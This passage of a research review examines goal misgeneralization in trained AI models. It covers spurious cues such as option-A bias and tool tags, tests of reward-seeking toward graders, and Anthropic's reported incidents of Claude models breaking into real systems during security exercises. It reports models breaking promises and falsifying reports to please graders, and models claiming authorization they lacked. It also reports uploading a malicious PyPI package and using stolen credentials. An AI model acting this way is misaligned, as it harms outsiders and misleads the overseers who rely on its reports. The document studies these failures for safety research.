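Mishra and colleagues also tested their models on 50 multiple-choice questions in biology, computer science, formal logic, management and chemistry, none of which had appeared in the training. After biased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A on 72% to 80% of the questions, depending on the seed, compared with 24% to 32% after shuffled training. One run of Qwen2.5 3B chose A 82% of the time, compared with 34% for its control. The margin of error on 50 questions is up to about 14 points, so the largest increases are real, but the test is too small to compare models closely or to show much about individual subjects.

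An even narrower test asked each model the same question about choosing a career 50 times. Option A was to earn money by killing people, and option B was to earn it through honest work. The biased version of Qwen2.5 1.5B chose killing 84% of the time, compared with 4% for both the original model and the control. When the researchers swapped the two options, the biased model never chose killing, so it had learned to prefer the letter rather than the harmful option. For Qwen2.5 3B, the rate rose from 4% to 26%, and most of the larger models stayed near zero. Asking 50 times gives a good estimate for this one question, but not for harmful options in general.

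The researchers then tried to reverse the damage with 200 more steps of reinforcement learning on the shuffled options. On the mathematics test, the judge's measure of decoupling fell from 65.9% to 0.7% for Qwen2.5 3B, but only from 42.7% to 25.4% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 29.1% to 11.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The preference for A was harder to remove outside mathematics. After the extra training, two of the Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the 50 general questions, no less often than before. Two runs of Llama 3.2 3B chose A on 76% and 72%. On the career question, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when killing was option A. A developer who checked only the mathematics scores could conclude too early that a model had recovered.

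The experiment used a single, very strong cue. The right option was A in every biased training question, so none of them gave the models a reason to stop choosing A. The experiment does not show how many exceptions would have been enough to make them stop.

### Tags that suggest a tool

In *Spurious Tool Use*, the cue indicates which tool goes with a question but doesn't reveal the answer. The training set mixed 500 tagged factual questions with 500 untagged mathematics problems, for which the agent could run Python code. The reward depended only on the final answer. After training, the researchers gave the agent each mathematics problem with and without the tag and compared how often it searched the web:

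| Tag | Searches on harder problems, with and without tag | Searches on school problems, with and without tag |
|---|---|---|
| A label resembling a web-index entry | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| An instruction to mark the final answer with answer tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

The largest increase in the search rate was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on school problems. In agents trained without any tag, adding one raised the rate by at most 1.8 points.

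Final answers can hide this behaviour. The agent searched far more often with the web-index label, but it still scored 83.0% on the school problems, compared with 84.4% without the label. It could ignore what it found and still answer correctly. The instruction about answer tags lowered the score more, from 93.4% without it to 81.6% with it.

All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model. Each training run used a single seed and lasted only 30 steps, or about two passes through the 1,000 training questions. An increase of 39 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but another seed might well change which tag has the strongest effect.

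### How often the tag must agree

The researchers also varied the agreement rate, here the share of tagged training questions that went with web search. They trained one agent at each level, using the instruction about answer tags. The table shows how much searches increased when they added the tag to a mathematics problem.

| Agreement rate | Increase on harder problems | Increase on school problems |
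|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect nearly vanishes at 70%. The small increases at 60% and 50% are about as large as those in agents that never saw a tag in training, so they are probably noise. The researchers suggest that there is a threshold, but they did only one run at each level and used only one kind of tag. Their data can't show where the threshold lies, or whether the drop would look as sudden when averaged over several runs.

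The shortcut persisted even when 20% of the tagged questions were exceptions, whereas agents in maze games usually stopped pursuing the wrong target by the time about 10% of levels were conflict levels. This may be because a mouse that goes to the wrong corner misses the cheese, while a language model that searches needlessly can still earn the full reward, so the exceptions only weakly discourage searching.

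### Competence and meaning

The reverse experiment put programming tags, such as the header of a Python notebook, in the mathematics problems, but the agent developed no comparable habit of running code. One possible explanation is that its validation score stayed at 45% to 50% on mathematics during training, while it rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions. Another is that the programming tags were less suggestive than the search tags.

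To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped the tags, adding those from factual questions to mathematics problems and vice versa. The table shows the increase in use of the tool that each tag accompanied in training, which was search for factual questions and Python for mathematics problems. Each range covers three tags and two test sets.

| Where the tag appeared in training | Tag suggests searching | Tag suggests programming |
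|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, where the agent improved | 7.7 to 39.2 points | 0.0 to 3.5 points |
| Mathematics problems, where it did not | −1.2 to 2.2 points | −0.3 to 5.2 points |

Only one combination produced a large effect. Agents trained without a tag also showed increases of up to 5.3 points in Python calls, so the 5.2-point increase in the table is not evidence of a shortcut. The researchers conclude that an agent must become competent with a tool before it can form a shortcut to it, and that the shortcut is stronger if the tag's meaning fits the tool.

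The evidence for competence is weaker than the evidence for meaning, because the factual questions and mathematics problems differed in subject and tool as well as in how much the agent improved. A better test would be to train the agent until it also improved at mathematics, then check whether the programming tags began to work.

The training method suggests a more specific explanation, that whether the agent links the tag to a tool depends on how much the tool raises the reward during training, not on how competent the agent is. If answers that use a search get higher rewards than the rest of their group, training strengthens whatever made the agent search, which may include the tag. If running Python doesn't improve the answers, answers that use it have no consistent advantage, so the reward doesn't encourage the agent to link the tag to Python.

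This would also explain why competence seemed to have the opposite effect in the experiment with option A. The cue in that experiment gave the answer away, so it was most useful to models that could not solve the problem, whereas a tag that only points to a tool is useful only if the tool helps.

An experiment on rating photographs supports the idea that a cue's meaning matters, but also shows that a cue can affect a model without it. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict how people rate image quality. They added a "high" or "low" text to each prompt, which matched the human rating for about 90% of the training images. The table gives the correlation between the model's and people's rankings of the images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last column shows how much the model's rating of the same image rose when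 the researchers switched from the "low" text to the "high" text.

| Added text | Correlation, text matches quality | Correlation, text reversed | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.11 |
| A neutral sentence, eight times or once | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.59 |
| A statement that the image's source is good or bad | 0.881 | −0.027 | 1.36 |
| A preliminary rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.878 | −0.011 | 1.37 |

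Control models, which saw the same texts paired with images at random, scored between 0.814 and 0.825 whatever the text. Texts about quality had by far the strongest effect. Repeating a neutral sentence changed the ratings about five times as much as the letters did, although neither carries any information about quality. The number of repetitions may be easier for the model to extract.

Before training, the model rated the same image 0.82 points higher with the high preliminary rating than with the low one. Training with random pairing reduced this gap to less than 0.01, while training with the misleading pairing increased it to 1.37. Reward can therefore strengthen or remove a tendency the model already has.

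Reward can also select between two behaviours that a model already has. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), rewarding correct answers under one label raised accuracy under that label from 40% to 63%, but lowered accuracy on identical questions under another label from 40% to zero.

### A penalty for needless tool calls

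The remedy in *Spurious Tool Use* adds a reward signal for each tool call. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, uses the question and the call to classify whether a competent model would need that tool to answer correctly. A right answer scores 1 and each needless call subtracts 0.5, so a right answer with two needless searches scores 0.

After training with this penalty, adding a tag to a mathematics problem raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy did not fall, and on the school problems with the web-index label the agent scored 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty.

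The penalty works because the judge adds information that the original reward lacked, which is that a mathematics problem doesn't call for a web search. This information is similar to the group labels that many remedies for image classifiers need, except that a language model provides it. The method depends on the judge recognising needless calls. That is easy when an agent searches the web to do a sum, but harder when a competent person might have used the tool. The results come from mathematics problems, on which an agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well. Testing whether the agent still searches when it should would require factual questions.

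## Whether the findings carry over to the goals of large models

Someone who expects large models to misgeneralize their goals because small networks follow planted cues is relying on three premises:

1. Some unintended goals earn nearly the same reward as the intended one throughout training, just as a spurious cue can predict nearly every label.
2. The influences that lead a network to a cue, such as a high agreement rate and easy extraction, also lead a model to a goal.
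3. These influences persist in larger models and after more pretraining.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the coin agent. It illustrates goal misspecification, where the goal developers set poorly reflects what they want, with a case in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no more accurate. The coin game probably remains the standard example of misgeneralization because its designers know exactly what they rewarded, which is much harder to establish for a large model.

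### Whether training leaves the goal open

Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. They consider both easy to meet, since almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. The analogy shows that selection can produce agents that pursue a proxy, but not how often this happens in machine learning, where the selection process is very different.

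One objection to applying these findings to large models is that benchmark designers make the cue agree with the label on purpose, while developers train large models on a huge variety of tasks. With enough variety, every simple proxy should fail somewhere in training. "Always choose option A" fails once someone shuffles the options, and "run to the right" doesn't apply outside one game.

But variety only removes proxies that depend on the details of particular tasks, so a proxy that works in every task survives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes one such proxy. A model could aim for whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards. By construction, this aim agrees with the reward in every training case. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, the aim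 agrees with the reward more often than the intended goal does. Colored MNIST has the same structure, since colour predicts the training labels more accurately than the digit's shape does. The first premise is therefore more convincing for a general goal such as approval than for the narrow goals that experimenters plant.

### Whether the same influences select goals

The maze experiments support the second premise, because cue amplification and gradient starvation both had counterparts there. Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to learn proxies that are *denser* than the reward, meaning that the agent encounters them more often, such as the keys that open chests. Ordinary image classification has no close equivalent, because every training image has a label, so agents may have an additional way to acquire the wrong goal.

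One can object that a goal is more than a rule for answering, because an agent with a goal finds new ways to reach it when the old ones fail, and an agent acting from habit does not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes a similar distinction between learning a shortcut policy and learning a shortcut reward function. By this standard, some of the evidence is weak. In the coin game, the part of the network that chose moves and the part that estimated reward had learned different proxies, so it is unclear which proxy was the agent's goal.

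Mishra and colleagues describe their models' preference for option A as goal misgeneralization, but a habit would explain it equally well. Choosing a letter takes only one step, so the test gives a model no chance to pursue option A by new means. The mouse that finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner is better evidence of a goal. The experiments therefore show fairly well that the same influences select *behaviour* in classifiers and agents, but they show less about goals that a model would pursue flexibly across many kinds of task.

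### Whether scale and pretraining weaken these influences

The evidence for the third premise is the most mixed, partly because "scale" can mean a larger network, more pretraining or more reinforcement learning. Larger image networks trained from scratch did no better on the worst group than smaller ones. Language models relied increasingly on grammar over surface features as pretraining increased. The larger Qwen models resisted the option-A shortcut, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. Mishra and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not determine susceptibility. They also found that a model's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its susceptibility, so developers would have to measure susceptibility during training.

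*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large pretrained vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It used 124 misleading patterns that occurred naturally in questions about real photographs, rather than cues planted for the test. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Pretraining on a wide variety of images had therefore not removed the problem by mid-2025, although newer models may do better.

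These errors are good evidence that large models use shortcuts, but weak evidence about the models' goals. To call them goal misgeneralization, we would need to know how often each pattern agreed with the right answer in the training data, whether that data was correctly labelled, and whether the models could have answered correctly without the misleading pattern. We would also need to know whether answering a question about a photograph counts as pursuing a goal.

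The conflicting results make more sense if pretraining changes which features are easy to extract, while models still tend to use the easy ones. Grammar became easy for RoBERTa to extract after it had trained on enough text. By the same process, a large language model can learn to represent a malicious author, a simulated environment or a grader's preferences, which a maze-running network could not. Scale would then remove some shortcuts and make others possible, so the third premise would be true of the general tendency but often false of any particular shortcut.

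### How many conflict cases are enough

If the findings carried over precisely, developers could take the number of conflict cases they need directly from these experiments. The table compares ordinary training in four experiments: the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, two mazes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the tool-choice experiment in *Spurious Tool Use*.

| Experiment | Failure still clear at | Failure rare or absent at | The percentage is a share of |
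|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 0% | 2% | All training levels |
| Cheese in the corner | 1% | About 10% | All training levels |
| Cheese on a dish | 0.1% | About 1% | All training levels |
| Choice of tool | 20% | 30% | Tagged training questions |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. In CoinRun, many of the 2% of levels are not true conflict cases, and a much smaller share might have been enough. In the tool experiment, if half of all questions carried a tag at every setting, as in the main version, 30% of tagged questions would be 15% of all questions.

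Even so, the thresholds range from about 1% to 15% or more, and other experiments widen the range. Some language models stopped relying on a cue when ten of 10,000 sentences (0.1%) were conflict cases, while image networks trained with 5% conflict cases still got a quarter of the conflicting digits wrong.

Part of the spread may come from how much reward a model loses by following the cue. In a maze with a conflict rate of 1%, following the cue loses nearly 1% of the total reward. A needless web search loses much less. In the agent trained with the instruction about answer tags, adding that instruction lowered accuracy on the harder mathematics problems from 57.4% to 48.8%. If 20% of tagged questions are exceptions, following the tag lowers average accuracy on tagged questions by at most about 1.7 points (0.2 × 8.6). The true loss is probably smaller, because the instruction also reduced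 accuracy by 5.2 points in an agent that had never trained with a tag. In terms of lost reward, a conflict rate of 20% in the tool experiment is close to a rate of 1% or 2% in a maze.

This adjustment can't produce a general number, though. The two cheese mazes have the same size, the same kind of agent and about the same loss for a wrong turn, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and the threshold in the dish maze also depended on how prominent the dish was. Any threshold therefore depends on at least how easy both features are to extract, the loss from following the wrong one and the length of training, so a developer who copied the 2% from CoinRun would have no good reason to expect it to work. The direction of the effect does carry over between experiments, since more conflict cases generally meant less misgeneralization.

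### What planted cues leave out

A benchmark has one or two known cues, while ordinary training data may contain thousands that nobody has listed. On UrbanCars, remedies for one cue often worsened performance where the other was misleading. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* found more hopefully that fine-tuning on synthetic examples of some misleading patterns also improved models' answers on patterns not included in that training. However, overall performance fell, which suggests that some of the associations the models lost had been useful.

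Planted cues are also visible in the input, so an experimenter can recolour a digit, move a coin or delete a tag and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A goal such as winning approval or finishing the task by any means isn't a property of the input, and no simple edit removes it.

Another gap is the reliability of the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in conflict levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. A game's code can check whether the agent reached the coin, but a person who grades a long proof or a large piece of software may not know whether it is correct.

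### When correct labels cannot settle the matter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analyse this last situation mathematically. They ask whether training can produce a model that honestly reports what it believes, including about facts that its developers can't check. One of their examples is a model that judges whether pieces of code are correct, with a human engineer supplying the labels. If *Y* is the truth about a piece of code, the reward for an answer is

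reward = 1 if the answer is the value of *Y* that the evaluator considers most probable, and 0 otherwise

An *honest* model gives the answer it considers most probable, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, a sufficiently capable model earns full reward by following either rule.

Suppose the engineer judges whether 1,000 pieces of code are correct and is right every time. The honest model and the evaluation simulator both match all 1,000 labels, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. If they later see 100 pieces with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest model calls them incorrect and the evaluation simulator calls them correct.

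The theorem concerns training methods that are indifferent between all models that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, such a method may produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues derive this from a more general result. If two goals require the same optimal behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, an indifferent method may produce a model that pursues the wrong one.

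Adding conflict cases, the usual remedy, fails here. The truth and the engineer's opinion differ only where the engineer is wrong, and in those cases the engineer's label rewards the wrong rule. If developers add the 100 difficult pieces of code with the engineer's labels, the evaluation simulator scores 1,100 and the honest model still scores 1,000. In a second theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. Conflict cases help only if someone can label them correctly, for instance by running tests that expose the hidden bugs.

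The first theorem is easy to overstate because the abstract leaves out its assumption that the training method is indifferent. The abstract says that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest model with certainty. Real training methods are not indifferent, because they have inductive biases. These could favour the truth and give the right result despite the tie, or favour the evaluator's opinion and give the wrong result every time. The theorem does not give the probability of either outcome. It does rule out the argument that a model must have learned the truth because all its labels were true.

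### Testing for reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues tried to find out which of two such rules real models had learned. A *reward-seeking* model, in their sense, represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves just like one that pursues the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

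1. They wrote descriptions of a fictional world in which the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expanded the descriptions into thousands of memos, articles and other documents.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the tested model on these documents, and another on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
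4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The documents describe what the authorities want but never how AI models behave, so that a model can't pick up the behaviour by imitation. For a behaviour *f*, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other authority doesn't) − (rate of *f* when the preferences are exchanged)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing authority's. The opposing authority is essential because a model told only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users share it. Most comparisons use log-odds instead of raw rates, so that behaviours that are already very common or very rare don't distort the result.

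They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the original model already favoured the grader. The absolute size of a gap is therefore less reliable than how the gap changes from one version of a model to another.

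The main test used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The behaviours were harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late training. The gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to all documents.

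In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
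| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before fine-tuning as it did after fine-tuning on documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion. This would make sense if the model already expected graders to reward task completion. The gap also widened in a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

Adding conflict cases to training may not remove the goal of satisfying the grader. Unlike a mouse that heads for an empty corner, a model that correctly predicts its grader loses no reward in the new cases developers add, because each one also has a grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that further training might merely update the model's beliefs about what graders reward. The difference between this goal and the intended one would show in cases with no grader, or with one the model can fool, but the reward can't correct the model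 there.

The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents could also change a model in unintended ways. Results from two outside models that had learned to cheat on programming tests give the method some support. On one matter of style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

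Whether the o3 result is goal misgeneralization depends on what the graders rewarded in training. If they gave full marks for finished tasks regardless of how the model finished them, the feedback was wrong by the developers' own standards, and the cause was misspecification. If the feedback was always right and the model still learned to serve the grader, "goal misgeneralization" fits much better. The answer also depends on the model's ultimate goal, and the test doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself.

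### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents, not part of a planned experiment, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

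In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged in its reasoning that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions.

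Anthropic suggests a possible cause that resembles a planted cue. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its setting is real may lean towards assuming it is simulated. That assumption would have been correct in those environments but wrong on the real internet. However, only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes showed the model excusing reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated, and this became rarer as training went on. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

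Anthropic tested what the models' actions depended on by editing the records of the incidents and letting the models continue from there, as in a paired test. Adding stronger evidence of a real target just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated alternative.

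Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but in the unedited record it continued to act against the company in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record for a long-established business hardly changed this rate (67%), but a banner stating that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and a note from the operator lowered it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it appeared to have permission, and hardly at all on further evidence that the company was real.

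Another possible explanation is that the models had learned to finish tasks rather than to finish them within limits. Pursuing either goal earns the same reward when a permitted solution exists, but the goals conflict when none does. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

Anthropic has also trained models on such conflict cases, by altering ordinary tasks so that a legitimate obstacle made them impossible and rewarding only accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. A later comparison took a model from midway through training and looked at two continuations, the final Mythos 5 and a version trained on more of these and similar tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher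 scores mean more biased reasoning, the starting model averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the other version averaged 2.8. This is the closest parallel in a large model to adding conflict levels to a maze, but it is a single comparison in simulated scenarios scored by a language model, and it measured biased reasoning rather than break-ins.

Some evidence also supports faulty rewards as a cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating. That version carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. If similar flaws in training rewarded Mythos 5 for crossing boundaries, its behaviour would not meet the condition that training feedback was correct.

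To call the incidents goal misgeneralization, one would therefore need to know which training tasks produced the behaviour, whether their rewards were right, and what the models believed about their situation. If Mythos 5 sincerely mistook the internet for a simulation, it made a factual error while pursuing an acceptable goal, but if it would have continued whatever it believed, its goal was at fault. Its indifference to strong evidence suggests a faulty goal, while its response to the explicit statement suggests a factual error. For Opus 4.7, the uncertainty is whether it believed it had permission. It usually said that it was authorised, but whenever Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it conceded that nobody had.

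The definitions also require a standard for poor performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that Shah and colleagues give no formal reference value for it, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret. Regret works in a maze, where the best possible reward is clear. In a security exercise with no permitted solution, the best behaviour is to stop and report the problem, which earns nothing if the only reward is for finding the hidden information. To identify the break-ins as failures, the reward would have to count the harm to outsiders, which the score for these exercises did not.
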